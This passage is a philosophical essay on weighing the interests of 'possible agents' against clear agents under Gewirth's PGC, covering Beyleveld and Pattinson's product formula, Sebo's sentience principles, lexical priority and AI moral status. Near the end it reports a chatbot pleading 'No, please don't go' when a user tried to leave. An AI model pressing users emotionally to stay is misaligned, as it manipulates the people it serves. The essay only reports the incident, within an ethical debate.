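In 2010, Beyleveld and Pattinson complained that Holm and Coggon had themselves recognised the "ceteris paribus rider" (the condition that other things are equal), and so should have been wary of generalising from particular examples. The complaint is reasonable given their work as a whole, but less reasonable as a defence of the sentence about the mother, which doesn't include the rider.

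### Weighing different losses

The 2010 reply contains a general rule for different-interest conflicts. Beyleveld and Pattinson say that one must compare the product of interest and status on each side. Let S be a being's status and I the importance of the interest it stands to lose, with p for the possible agent and c for the clear agent. The possible agent prevails when

S(p) × I(p) > S(c) × I(c)

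Since the clear agent's status is 1, the right-hand side is simply I(c). Dividing both sides by I(p) gives

S(p) > I(c) / I(p)

The ratio on the right is the break-even status, at which a possible agent's claim balances the clear agent's. The possible agent wins if its status is higher than this and loses if it is lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that a life is worth 100 and dental care is worth 5. An unconscious patient will die without treatment, but Carl will go without dental care if the patient is treated. The break-even status is 5 / 100, or 0.05. If the patient's status is 0.10, the patient's claim comes to 10 against Carl's 5, and the patient should get the treatment. If it is 0.02, the patient's claim comes to 2, and Carl should get his dental care. Beyleveld and Pattinson give no such figures, and probably no one could.

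The break-even status rises with the importance of what Carl would lose. In the table below, the possible agent always stands to lose its life, which has a weight of 100. All the weights are again invented.

| What the clear agent would lose | Weight | Break-even status | Who wins if the possible agent's status is 0.10 | Who wins if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small amount of income | 1 | 0.01 | Possible agent | Possible agent |
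| Dental care | 5 | 0.05 | Possible agent | Clear agent |
| The use of a limb | 25 | 0.25 | Clear agent | Clear agent |
| Life | 100 | 1 | Clear agent | Clear agent |

In the same-interest conflict in the last row, I(c) equals I(p), so the break-even status is 1, which no possible agent can reach. Whatever the weights, the clear agent wins if its interest is at least as important as the possible agent's, because a possible agent's status is always below 1 and S(p) × I(p) is therefore less than I(p). A possible agent wins only if it stands to lose something more important than the clear agent does, and the difference is large enough to make up for its lower status.

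The formula counts only generic interests. A clear agent's whim has no weight, so the generic interests of even a possible agent of very low status can override it. Beyleveld and Pattinson say in a note that bacteria still require protection against whims, although any generic interest of a clear agent may override the interests of bacteria.

Beyleveld and Pattinson do not explain why Agnes should multiply status by importance. One way to justify it is to treat status as an ordinary probability and compare the two mistakes she could make. Take the patient whose status is 0.10:

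- Agnes gives Carl his dental care, and the patient is an agent. She has put a good worth 5 ahead of one worth 100, a mistake of size 95. The chance of this is 0.10, so the expected size of the mistake is 9.5.
- Agnes treats the patient, and the patient is not an agent. She has wasted dental care worth 5 that Carl had a claim to. The chance of this is 0.90, so the expected size of the mistake is 4.5.

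Treating the patient has the smaller expected mistake. In general, comparing expected mistakes favours the possible agent exactly when S(p) × I(p) exceeds I(c), so it gives the same results as the product formula.

Agnes could instead try to make as few mistakes as possible, whatever their size. She would then give Carl his dental care, because that has a 90 per cent chance of being the right choice. On this rule, a possible agent would need a status above 0.5 to win, however much more it had to lose. The product formula favours possible agents more because it accounts for how bad each mistake would be.

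Case-by-case weighing can still favour a clear agent who stands to lose less than life. In vitro fertilisation produces spare embryos, which clinics may discard or use for research. Beyleveld argues that both practices can be justified, if they are necessary, because they help to avoid the harm that childlessness causes some women. The embryo loses its life and the woman avoids a lesser harm, but she comes first because the embryo's status is so low. If childlessness had a weight of 20 and life a weight of 100, for instance, an embryo would need a status above 0.2 to prevail, which is far more than Beyleveld would give it.

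The embryo's interests still affect how the clinic should behave. Beyleveld says agents must treat spare embryos with "dignity". More tentatively, he suggests that precaution gives some reason not to split embryos deliberately and some reason to let other women use the spare ones. Holm and Coggon might call these token gestures, but letting another woman carry a spare embryo could save it from being destroyed, and the genetic mother's interest in having a child of her own does not require its destruction.

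### The chance that each loss will happen

The two-factor formula assumes that each side will definitely suffer the loss in question, but Beyleveld's needs calculus does not. In his calculus, the risk to each party depends on the probability that it is an agent, the severity of the harm if it is one, and the probability that the action will cause the harm. He does not say how to combine these three factors. Multiplying them is simplest and best fits the 2010 formula.

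Adding the third factor changes the case of the pregnant woman. Suppose that continuing the pregnancy gives her a one in fifty chance of dying, while an abortion is certain to kill the fetus. If a life is worth 100, her side comes to 1 × 100 × 0.02, or 2. The fetus's side comes to S(p) × 100, so the two sides are equal when the fetus's status is 0.02. Even though both lives are at stake, Agnes can no longer settle the conflict just by observing that the woman ranks higher, and has to ask whether the fetus's status is above or below 0.02.

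Most dangerous pregnancies resemble this case more than Beyleveld's unreal one, because doctors usually face risks rather than near-certainties. So when a clear agent and a possible agent stand to lose the same thing, the clear agent is guaranteed to win only if it is at least as likely to suffer the loss. Otherwise, a possible agent facing certain death may outweigh a clear agent facing only a small risk of it. Beyleveld thinks the fetus is very unlikely to be an agent, so he would probably still favour the woman even if her risk were quite low. But he would have to reach this result by weighing, and it could change if her risk were small enough.

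The weighing also includes the chance that an action will do any good. An operation with a one in twenty chance of saving a possible agent's life counts for less than one that will almost certainly save it, and any harm the operation might do counts against it. So a possible agent whose status is above the break-even figure in the table can still lose a conflict if the treatment it needs is unlikely to work.

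### Sebo's three principles for uncertain sentience

Philosophers who base moral status on sentience instead of agency face a similar problem. Sebo distinguishes three principles for treating beings that may or may not be sentient:

- An incautionary principle permits us to treat them as non-sentient.
- A precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient.
- An expected value principle requires us to multiply our subjective probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

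He concludes that the second and third are more plausible than the first, and that both require us to give many beings at least partial moral status. He adds that this makes morality more demanding than we might have thought and more often leaves us clueless about what to do.

The dental care example shows how far the principles can diverge. Suppose Carl is certainly sentient, another being has the stated probability of being sentient, and its life has the same value as his if it is.

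| Principle | Being's life (probability 0.10) against Carl's dental care | Being's life (probability 0.02) against Carl's dental care | Being's life (either probability) against Carl's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incautionary | Agnes may favour Carl | Agnes may favour Carl | Agnes may favour Carl |
| Precautionary | The being wins | The being wins | Tie |
| Expected value | The being wins | Carl wins | Carl wins |

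Sebo's expected value principle gives the same results as Beyleveld and Pattinson's product formula. Their view is called precautionary, but in conflicts involving possible agents it works like the expected value principle. It resembles Sebo's precautionary principle only for clear agents, whom Agnes must treat as agents without any discount for doubt. If she also applied that principle to possible agents, the fetus's life would count as much as the woman's, and Beyleveld's argument for the abortion would fail.

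In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) uses probabilities to measure how confident someone is. He imagines being 90 per cent confident in a theory of mind on which plants are not sentient and 10 per cent confident in one on which they are. He thinks it would be wrong to act on the first theory and ignore the second. The 10 per cent is a judgment, based on evidence and argument, about whether plants are sentient. Further evidence could change it, and someone could criticise it as too high or too low.

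Beyleveld and Pattinson treat precautionary status as a construct for practical purposes, so it does not measure confidence in this sense. A status of 0.10 doesn't mean that Agnes is 10 per cent confident that the patient is an agent.

The comparison of expected mistakes justifies multiplying only if 0.10 is a real estimate of how likely Agnes is to be wrong. Sebo can use this comparison because his probabilities are such estimates. Beyleveld and Pattinson can't use it while they treat status as a construct, so they need another reason for multiplying. A general commitment to giving possible agents proportionate protection isn't enough, because it doesn't determine which rule Agnes should use. A rule that squared status before multiplying would also favour higher status and greater losses, but it would reduce the patient's claim in the example from 10 to 1, and Carl's dental care would win.

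The two approaches also differ in what they multiply the probability by. Sebo uses the moral value a being would have if it were sentient, which may vary between beings. He describes a choice between saving an elephant and saving a mouse. Peter Singer would favour the elephant if it can suffer more, although he holds that equal amounts of suffering matter equally. Shelly Kagan would add that an elephant's suffering matters more in itself. Beyleveld and Pattinson allow no such variation among agents, because all agents hold the generic rights equally. If the mouse is an agent, its life ranks as high as the elephant's or Carl's, so any discount must come from doubt about whether it is an agent.

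The two approaches can also rank the same being differently because they depend on different capacities. Sebo (2024) reports in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* that the philosopher Jonathan Birch regards second-trimester human fetuses, and patients diagnosed with persistent vegetative state, as candidates for sentience. Beyleveld gives even the earliest embryo some status, because it belongs to a species whose members can come to behave like agents. Conversely, an animal that clearly feels pain but never acts on reasons could have nearly full weight in a theory based on sentience and much less in one based on agency.

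In 2022 Sebo left open how to choose between the expected value principle and the precautionary principle. He recommended considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and, all else equal, giving priority to those more likely to matter. Like the clause in the 2000 essay, "all else equal" allows a being less likely to matter to take priority when it has more to lose. Sebo considers treating a subject as an object the worse mistake, but he recognises that treating an object as a subject can lead us to put it ahead of a real subject unnecessarily. Beyleveld and Pattinson's proviso about more important requirements of the PGC guards against the same danger.

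By 2024, Sebo had set a threshold, arguing that a being with at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering deserves some moral consideration. He treats it as an open question whether a higher chance earns more. Using the product formula means answering yes, because it makes a being's weight rise in proportion to its status. The formula has no threshold above zero, but a very low status has much the same effect in a conflict with a clear agent. The interest of a possible agent with a status of 0.001 would outweigh the clear agent's only if it were more than a thousand times as important.

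Such a being might affect the decision far more if Agnes could add its claim to those of others. Sebo thinks we should extend some consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AI systems. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of books by Sebo, Birch and Webb Keane, raises the possibility that the combined interests of insects, or of near-future AI systems, could outweigh those of humans. On the illustrative figures, a being with a status of 0.001 has a claim to life worth 0.1. Each such claim would lose to Carl's on its own, but 51 of them together would outweigh his claim to dental care, and 1,001 would outweigh his claim to life.

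Beyleveld and Pattinson's formula covers a conflict between one possible agent and one clear agent, so it doesn't settle whether Agnes may add claims together. Gewirth's reasoning about taxes for healthcare suggests that she may not, since it doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. If the same restriction applies to possible agents, Carl's life takes priority over the lives of any number of drowning pigs.

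## What happens when the weights cannot be measured

The weights in the examples so far are invented, and Beyleveld and Pattinson doubt that anyone could replace them with real ones. In their 2010 reply, they concede that a precise comparison needs cardinal values, numbers that show how much more one thing counts than another, for both moral status and the importance of an interest. For the most part, they have only rankings. Gewirth's criterion, which ranks goods by how much action depends on them, puts life above education but does not measure how much more important life is. Beyleveld and Pattinson think it clear that a chimpanzee has a higher status than a human embryo, but they cannot say how much higher.

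Their chapter for Dahlin and colleagues gives numbers only for the ends of each scale. A clear agent has a status of 1 and a table has a status of 0, and life has an importance of 1, or 100 per cent. Everything in between can at best be ranked, and some pairs cannot be ranked against each other. According to a note in the chapter, one need ultimately ranks above another if nobody can have the second without the first. Life outranks education on this test because a person must be alive to learn. But a person can have either sight or hearing without the other, so the test does not rank them.

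### The same rankings, opposite verdicts

Suppose Agnes faces two conflicts. In the first, a chimpanzee will die unless Carl loses the use of a limb. In the second, an embryo will die unless the chimpanzee loses the use of a limb. The two sets of numbers below give the same rankings: life matters more than a limb, and Carl's status is higher than the chimpanzee's, which is higher than the embryo's.

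| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of life | 100 | 100 |
| Importance of a limb | 10 | 60 |
| Carl's status | 1 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee's status | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Embryo's status | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Chimpanzee's life against Carl's limb | 30 against 10: the chimpanzee wins | 30 against 60: Carl wins |
| Embryo's life against chimpanzee's limb | 1 against 3: the chimpanzee wins | 20 against 18: the embryo wins |

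Both verdicts change even though the rankings stay the same. An official who knew only the rankings would have no reason to prefer one column to the other.

Beyleveld would reject the second column, because he thinks the probability that an embryo is an agent is "very small indeed". The ranking doesn't show how small that probability is, since an embryo could come last and still have a status of 0.2. His confidence must come from something else, presumably how far-fetched the stories are in which an embryo is secretly an agent.

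### What a decision-maker would need to know

The product formula, which multiplies status by importance on each side, works with less than a full set of measurements. Rearranged, it gives victory to the possible agent when

I(p) / I(c) > S(c) / S(p)

The left side is the importance of the possible agent's interest divided by that of the clear agent's, and the right side is the clear agent's status divided by the possible agent's. In the first column of the table, life is ten times as important as a limb and Carl's status is a little over three times the chimpanzee's, so the chimpanzee's life outweighs Carl's limb. Agnes could multiply every figure for importance by a thousand without changing the result.

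Rough limits on the weights are often enough to settle a conflict. If Agnes is sure that life is at least twenty times as important as a certain dental treatment, and that a patient's status is at least a tenth of Carl's, she can decide for the patient without knowing either ratio exactly. This is probably why Beyleveld expects conflicts with several variables to be "relatively unproblematic" only in extreme cases.

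The rearranged formula also bears on Beyleveld and Pattinson's doubt that scales of status and interest can be made commensurable in a non-arbitrary way. If they mean that the two scales need a common unit, the doubt is misplaced. Status and importance can differ in kind and still combine, provided that each has meaningful ratios of its own. If one worker puts in three times as many hours as another but earns half as much per hour, the first earns more in total, and we can work this out without deciding how many hours equal a pound an hour.

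But the wages example works because pay is hours multiplied by rate. People could dispute whether a moral claim is status multiplied by importance, with each factor counting equally. If Agnes had to square status first, the chimpanzee's claim in the first column would fall from 30 to 9 and Carl would keep his limb, although both ratios would be unchanged. So Agnes also needs to know how much each factor counts when she combines them.

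Beyleveld and Pattinson acknowledge this difficulty in the chapter for Dahlin and colleagues. They write that even if someone could assign the numbers, a probability of agency of 0.5 need not carry the same weight as an importance of 0.5. Under the 2010 formula it does, because halving either factor halves the claim. The later remark therefore leaves open how to weigh probability against importance, which the formula had seemed to settle, and they do not offer another formula.

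One way to fix the third piece is to measure importance in chances of death. Suppose Carl will lose a limb unless he has an operation that might kill him. If the operation is worth having only when the risk of death is at most 10 per cent, life is ten times as important as the limb. Health economists ask patients questions like this. Importance measured this way can simply be multiplied by a probability. Beyleveld asks in a note whether a tiny chance of catastrophe is on a par with a nearly certain trifle, and this multiplication provides an answer.

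The method faces two obstacles. People give different answers depending on what they want to do with their lives, but Gewirth's ranking is supposed to hold for any agent, whatever its purposes. The method also needs status to be a genuine probability, and Beyleveld and Pattinson deny that it is.

In a footnote to the 2010 reply, they suggest that the scales might become commensurable if precautionary probability were defined in terms of the generic interests a being can be seen to have. A chimpanzee shows signs of an interest in life, in freedom from pain and in moving about, while an embryo shows an interest in little more than life. If status were the share of an agent's interests that a being displays, both scales would be based on generic interests. They leave the idea undeveloped, so as not to create "hostages to fortune". Someone would still have to say how much each interest contributes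 to the total. It is also unclear why an embryo's life should count for less because the embryo has few other interests.

### Indirect application

When the scales cannot be combined, Beyleveld and Pattinson turn to what Gewirth called the indirect application of the PGC. The principle applies directly to what one agent does to another, and indirectly when it justifies procedures and institutions whose decisions people must then comply with. In a chapter about rewriting the judgments in landmark medical cases, Pattinson likewise says that it is necessary to apply the PGC indirectly in conflicts with several variables. According to the 2010 reply, the people whom the PGC authorises to make such judgments must make them openly and in good faith, and be answerable for them.

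The authority comes from what Gewirth called the method of consent. Beyleveld explains that this method justifies obligations arising from decisions made through procedures the PGC authorises, and that democratic decisions of this kind can bind people who disagree. He applies it to disputes that the PGC does not settle, such as whether to drive on the left or the right, and to disputes so complex that even rational and well-informed people could hardly be expected to agree.

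It matters which of these situations Agnes is in when she weighs the chimpanzee's life against Carl's limb. On the roads, either rule will do as long as everyone follows it. But an official can misjudge how much more important a life is than a limb if there is a fact about it, and only then, and if she does, she wrongs somebody, however sincere she is. Beyleveld and Pattinson leave open whether there is such a fact, since they say that the scales may turn out to be commensurable.

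Even if the theory is complete, some questions have to be settled case by case. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld*, a retrospect on his own work, Beyleveld warns against specifying what agents need in much detail when arguing for the PGC. Peanuts are healthy for most people but can kill someone with an allergy. Similarly, "dental care" can mean a cosmetic repair or treatment for an abscess that could spread. No list drawn up in advance could settle how important dental care is, so whoever applies the principle must find out what the particular patient stands to lose.

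### What ranking settles by itself

An official who can only rank beings by status and by what they have at stake can settle two kinds of conflict besides same-interest conflicts and conflicts with mere whims. If two beings have the same status, the one with more at stake wins. A being with both higher status and more at stake also wins, so Carl's life comes before the chimpanzee's limb.

The only conflicts that ranking alone cannot settle are those in which the being with the lower status has the more important interest at stake. Every case in which a possible agent's interest could outweigh a clear agent's generic interest is of this kind, so each depends on somebody's judgement about how large the differences in status and importance are. Holm and Coggon could use this point. They were wrong that the clear agent must always win, but when the precautionary view settles a conflict without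 such judgement, the clear agent wins unless it has only a whim at stake.

Beyleveld and Pattinson also treat a clear agent's priority over bacteria as settled. They point out that people kill bacteria by washing, living cells by scratching and insects by travelling. An agent who tried to spare them all could hardly exercise its own rights. The PGC cannot require this "suicidal martyrdom", because the argument for the principle begins with an agent claiming rights for itself. It follows that agents need not stop acting to spare bacteria, but the stronger claim that an agent's smallest generic interest outweighs any number of bacteria requires the further judgement that the status of bacteria is extremely low.

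The discussion of abortion in the chapter for Dahlin and colleagues shows that ranking soon stops giving an answer. Chris, who is pregnant, is a clear agent. If Chris and the fetus cannot both live, ranking puts Chris first. If Chris cannot decide, an abortion should go ahead unless there is clear evidence that Chris would have chosen to die.

When Chris's life is not at stake, Beyleveld and Pattinson ask on what basis to decide and who should decide. Chris has the strongest claim to do so, but not a completely free hand, since that would imply that the fetus has no status. They then propose different limits for different stages:

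- Until the fertilised ovum can no longer split to produce more than one child, Chris has complete discretion, so there can be no objection to the morning-after pill.
- Up to at least 12 weeks, Chris's wishes could decide, because continuing the pregnancy carries a greater risk to Chris's life and physical health than an abortion carried out according to best practice.
- Once the fetus's brain and responses suggest that it is aware of its surroundings, only a threat to Chris's life or basic well-being justifies an abortion.

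None of these limits follows from ranking. At 12 weeks, for instance, Chris faces only a small additional risk, so Beyleveld and Pattinson must judge that the fetus's status is low enough for Chris's wishes to prevail. The first limit is harder to explain, because they give even the earliest embryo some status but leave the decision entirely to Chris. They could answer that pregnancy always affects a person's generic interests, so a decision to end one is never a mere whim.

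They also make the answer depend on where Chris lives. In complex cases, such as some involving fetal abnormality, they would give Chris more discretion in a state that offers parents little support after birth, because continuing the pregnancy would then be a greater burden on Chris. They suspect that many states do the reverse. An official can at least investigate how much support a state offers.

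### Hypothetical bills and judgments

Pattinson's 2023 book shows how a political leader or an appeal judge might reason in this way when responding to new technologies. He applies his theory, "contextual legal idealism", to four of them. He uses Explanatory Notes to imaginary bills in the UK Parliament to discuss heritable genome editing (altering DNA that descendants will inherit) and cybernetic biohacking (experimenting on one's own body with technology). He uses imaginary appeal judgments to discuss ectogestation (growing a fetus outside the body) and the revival of people frozen after death.

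These forms suit the fallback well. Explanatory Notes set out what a bill is meant to do, and an appeal judgment gives the losing side reasons that lawyers can examine and a later court or Parliament can reject. The form also affects which answers are possible. Legislators can set a limit in weeks and accept that it will fit some cases badly, while a judge has to decide between the parties in front of her under existing law.

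In the ectogestation case, a court must decide whether doctors may lawfully remove a fetus at 22 weeks and transfer it to an artificial womb. On the precautionary view, a judge could settle part of this by ranking the pregnant woman's life above the fetus's if the transfer were likely to kill her and leaving the fetus in place were not. But if the operation meant only pain and a longer recovery for her and greatly improved the fetus's chance of survival, no ranking would settle the question, and the judge would have to weigh a clear agent's lesser interest against a possible agent's life.

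The fallback relies on people whom the PGC authorises, and existing officials may lack that authority. Beyleveld and Pattinson observe in the chapter for Dahlin and colleagues that no country has the PGC as its supreme constitutional principle. They hold that people can still have a duty to obey unjust laws, because forcing the PGC on a society that does not accept it could lead to worse violations of it. An English judge may therefore have to tolerate compromises over abortion that an ideal official would not. People might have a duty to obey her ruling even if it is not the judgement that indirect application requires.

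### Whether official discretion guides anyone

The appeal to officials seems to support Holm and Coggon's complaint that the precautionary view gives little guidance. A doctor who asks whether to fund the unconscious patient learns that someone in authority should decide, and that person learns that she should use her judgement. As the first table shows, two honest officials could accept every ranking, publish their reasons in full and still reach opposite verdicts. A fixed rule in favour of clear agents would at least give the doctor an answer.

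Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that they never claimed to have a precise tool. They say that precaution's usefulness for assigning a particular status depends on precision, but that the general idea can be sound without it. They are right, though this concedes much of Holm and Coggon's point about usefulness. A better answer is that officials who cannot measure the weights are still not free to do as they like.

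*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024), which concerns precaution in public policy, helps to show why. It discusses a rule for choosing when several rankings of the options are permissible and there is no way to pick one. An option is acceptable if it comes first on at least one permissible ranking, and unacceptable otherwise. In the earlier example, a life has a weight of 100 and dental care a weight of 5, and reasonable officials might put the unconscious patient's status anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. The health service could fund the patient, fund Carl, or hold a draw, which would use up money and leave each of them with only a 40 per cent chance.

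| Option | Value if the patient's status is 0.10 | Value if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 10 | 2 |
| Give Carl dental care | 5 | 5 |
| Hold the draw | 6 | 2.8 |

An official may treat the patient or give Carl his dental care, since each comes first in one column. She may not hold the draw, although it looks like a fair compromise, because it comes second in both columns and would not come first at any status between the two. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggested that if one of two incomparable options is permissible, so is the other. Stewart uses a case with the same structure to show that this is not always true.

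Stewart gives a reason against letting precaution replace weighing entirely when weighing becomes difficult, though not against using it to choose between the two remaining options. Peterson had argued that a rule rejecting whichever option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe conflicts with trade-offs between risk and benefit. Critics answered that his proof assumed that all outcomes are comparable. Stewart proves without that assumption that the rule is inconsistent with accepting the riskier option even once. If the death of a possible agent counts as a catastrophe, Beyleveld already accepts such an option when he allows fertility clinics to discard spare embryos. Incomparable weights would then not entitle him to fall back on a rule that always protects the possible agent's life.

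Stewart instead proposes weighing first and then applying precaution, by choosing the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the table this favours Carl, whose dental care is worth 5 at any status, while treating the patient may be worth only 2. But the outcome changes if the official counts losses instead of benefits. Carl loses 5 if the patient is treated, but the patient could lose as much as 10 if Carl gets his dental care, so the cautious choice is now to treat the patient. Since the PGC forbids depriving agents of what they need, counting losses may fit it better. An official who relied on caution would still have to defend that choice in her reasons.

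Having to give reasons also ties officials to their earlier decisions. If a court rules that the chimpanzee's life comes before Carl's limb, it must also put the chimpanzee's life before Carl's dental care, which matters less than a limb, and give the same protection to the life of any being with a higher status than the chimpanzee. The ruling doesn't commit the court to any decision about an embryo. As such rulings accumulate, they leave less room for discretion and give doctors guidance, even though nobody has measured the weights.

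Consistency will not make different courts agree, since a court that began by favouring Carl could build up an equally coherent set of rulings. Beyleveld accepts that legal systems may legitimately draw their lines in different places. He says Gewirth's followers still have to specify "the limits of permissible discretion", and suggests that evidence about people could help. For example, if those who approve of abortion only before 21 weeks cared as much about other people as opponents of abortion do, but those who also approve of it later cared less, that would be a reason to prohibit it after 21 weeks. He adds that he has no reason to believe this is so.

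## What a fixed priority for clear agents would require

A legislature could remove most of this discretion by giving clear agents a fixed priority. No gain to a possible agent, however large, could make up for a loss to a clear one, so officials would no longer have to judge how much more a life matters than a limb. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words in the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because A comes before B, even though the second letter of "azure" is Z.

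In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) takes the term "lexical priority" from the political philosopher John Rawls and applies it to any view on which some reason always takes precedence over some good, however much of that good is at stake. Cardinal Newman, for example, thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

Ordinary numbers can't represent a lexical priority. If you add any positive number to itself enough times, the total will exceed any other number, which mathematicians call the Archimedean property. So if suffering and sin both had weights on one scale, enough suffering would outweigh a sin. Someone who accepts a lexical priority has to deny that the two share a scale.

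When Agnes uses the product formula, she must consider what both sides would lose before she knows whose interests prevail. With a fixed priority, she can stop once she finds a clear agent whose claim has priority. The possible agent's interests determine what she should do only when no clear agent has such a claim.

### Four versions of the rule

How much possible agents would lose depends on which of a clear agent's concerns have priority, and over whom. There are at least four versions:

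- **The wish rule.** Anything a clear agent wants comes before anything a possible agent needs.
- **The rights rule.** Any generic right of a clear agent comes before any interest of a possible agent.
- **The equal-stakes rule.** A clear agent comes first if what it would lose is at least as important as what the possible agent would lose.
- **The bacteria rule.** Any generic interest of a clear agent comes first, but only over beings at the very bottom of the scale of possible agents.

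The table applies them to Carl, the unconscious patient and a bacterium. "Open" means that the rule does not settle the conflict.

| Conflict | Wish rule | Rights rule | Equal-stakes rule | Bacteria rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's life against the patient's life | Carl | Carl | Carl | Open |
| Carl's dental care against the patient's life | Carl | Carl | Open | Open |
| Carl's whim against the patient's life | Carl | Open | Open | Open |
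| Carl's dental care against the bacterium's life | Carl | Carl | Open | Carl |
| Carl's whim against the bacterium's life | Carl | Open | Open | Open |

Holm and Coggon charge that, under precaution, a possible agent's rights must in practice yield to the *rights* of a clear one, which is the rights rule. Anyone who accepts the rights rule must also accept the equal-stakes rule and the bacteria rule, which cover a narrower range of conflicts. Beyleveld and Pattinson accept both narrower rules but reject the rights rule.

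The equal-stakes rule follows from the product formula as long as both losses are equally likely. It also follows if Agnes squares status before multiplying, or uses any other method that gives more weight to higher status and to greater losses. So this rule doesn't require a fixed priority or any agreement about how to measure the weights.

It would be a mistake to add that the clear agent comes first *only* if it has at least as much to lose. Every bacterium's life would then come before Carl's dental care. Importance would have a fixed priority over status, and status would only break ties between equal losses, which is a view nobody in the debate defends.

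### The priority over bacteria

Beyleveld and Pattinson hold that someone who applies the PGC in good faith should treat any generic interest of a clear agent as overriding the interests of bacteria, even their interest in staying alive. They rank bacteria low because of how bacteria behave, and they call this a scientific claim, so evidence that some bacterium had learned from experience would be a reason to reconsider its rank.

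Their other reason is that sparing all bacteria would require self-destruction, which morality cannot demand. They add that agents can often protect beings with greater capacities without sacrificing themselves. Carl can give up his dental care to protect a chimpanzee and go on living much as before. The argument from self-destruction is therefore weaker for beings with greater capacities, and it can't support a rule that covers every possible agent.

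For bacteria, weighing interests can produce almost the same result as a fixed priority. On the earlier figures, the life of a being with a status below 0.01 counts for less than a clear agent's interest in a small amount of income, the least important generic interest listed. If bacteria have a status this low, an official who weighed each conflict separately would favour the clear agent every time, and a fixed rule would only save her the work of weighing.

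The match isn't exact. A clear agent's loss can be arbitrarily small, such as a tenth of a penny, and if such losses count as generic, the interests of a possible agent with any status above 0 would outweigh some of them. Washing also kills many bacteria at once, so if their claims add up, the status of each would have to be much lower than 0.01. Beyleveld and Pattinson's rule is better understood as a practical shortcut, as their wording "as if" also suggests, than as a claim that the lives of bacteria could never carry weight, however many there were.

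The exception for whims also keeps the rule from completely dismissing the interests of possible agents. A laboratory may sterilise its equipment to protect its staff's health, but a technician who destroyed a culture for fun would breach a duty, although an extremely weak one.

### Two arguments for the rights rule

Carl has rights, whereas the patient is protected only by duties that agents owe as a precaution. This difference may seem enough to put Carl first, just as someone who owes £50 should repay it before giving £50 to charity. Huemer lists Gewirth among philosophers who have expressed absolutist views, so a follower of Gewirth might find this priority natural.

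But in Gewirth's theory, one clear agent's rights often give way to another's, as my right to my clothes does when a child is drowning. If the patient were a clear agent, Carl's right to dental care would give way to the patient's right to life. A defender of the rights rule has to explain why Carl's right should no longer give way as soon as there is any doubt about whether the patient is an agent.

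The difference in kind that Beyleveld and Pattinson describe doesn't supply the explanation either. The difference is that Carl can waive the health service's duty to him, while the patient can't waive any duty. The power to waive a duty affects who may decide what happens to an interest, not how important the interest is. A lender can waive repayment of a loan and a newborn baby can't waive being fed, but few people think this makes the duty to feed the baby weaker than the duty to repay the loan.

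The rights rule has a better claim to be predictable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, which mainly concerns threats to health and the environment, distinguishes rules from principles. A rule has precise consequences that follow automatically when its conditions are met, while people must interpret a principle in context. If a health service adopted the rights rule, a doctor could tell Carl in advance that he would receive his dental care. The patient's family would know that the decision did not depend on which official was on duty.

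According to the entry, case-by-case procedures avoid oversimplifying complex decisions. It also reports the philosopher Per Sandin's objection that a purely procedural version of precaution soon gets mixed up with so many other rules and principles that nobody can recognise it. Holm and Coggon could make much the same objection to leaving conflicts to officials' judgement.

However, a health service can be predictable without a fixed priority. When toxicologists lack good data on humans, they divide the exposure level found acceptable in animal experiments by a safety factor, usually 100. The encyclopedia's entry describes such figures as defaults, which regulators use until they have better information. A health service could similarly presume that clear agents come first and publish the kinds of case that would be exceptions, such as when a possible agent's life conflicts with a clear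 agent's minor treatment. Most patients would then know what to expect, and the unconscious patient would still have a chance of coming first.

### Wrongly treating something as an agent

Another argument for priority is that protecting a being that isn't an agent can harm one that is. Żuradzki (2021), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, calls this mistake over-attribution and complains that many writers consider only the opposite mistake. He discusses research on substitutes for living human brains, such as lab-grown human nerve tissue and animals with partly human brains. A regulator must permit or ban this research without knowing whether the substitutes have a higher moral status than the animals researchers may already use.

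If the regulator permits the research and the substitutes have this status, they suffer significant harm, though society can expect some benefit. If she bans it and they lack this status, nobody is worse off than before, but society loses the benefit. Żuradzki asks why even a very slight chance of wrongly permitting the research should lead her to prefer the ban.

This is a fair objection to always protecting the doubtful being, but it doesn't support always sacrificing it, because the regulator would then be ignoring the first mistake instead of the second. Żuradzki also treats an unnecessary ban as the loss of a benefit, not as a wrong to anybody.

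In *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, Danaher suggests that wrongly including robots and other artificial beings in the moral circle may be worse than wrongly excluding them, because time, attention and resources spent on them are no longer available for others. Some people reply that compassion grows with use, as a parent's love does when a second child arrives. Danaher likes the comparison but points out that the second child still takes time from the first.

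He supports this with a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, who asked roughly 1,000 US residents to place people, animals and parts of nature within a circle of moral concern. A third of them placed animals and nature ahead of marginalised or stigmatised people. Participants assigned the same total concern whether or not they favoured nature, which suggests that concern for one group comes at the expense of another.

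Danaher warns against reading too much into one study with an unrepresentative sample, and the study did not cover machines. His argument is also of limited use here because he assumes that artificial beings would receive a status close to that of humans. He says his assessment would be much less persuasive if their status were very low, and under precaution many possible agents have only a low status. He also thinks we can reduce the danger of wrongful exclusion by creating fewer artificial beings whose status is in doubt, but this option does not help the unconscious patient, who already exists.

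In *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, Kaczmarek (2026) finds that attributing moral status to AI systems that lack it is the more likely mistake in the short term, because people already make it. She mentions a writer who told a chatbot that she had to go because her child was crying, and was told "No, please don't go". She also cites reports that some soldiers are reluctant to use mine-clearing robots because they empathise with them. But she thinks that failing to recognise an AI system's moral status could do greater harm, and recommends considering this danger in proportion to more pressing problems. An official who weighs interests against each other can do that, but one who followed the rights rule would have to disregard the danger whenever a clear agent had any generic interest at stake.

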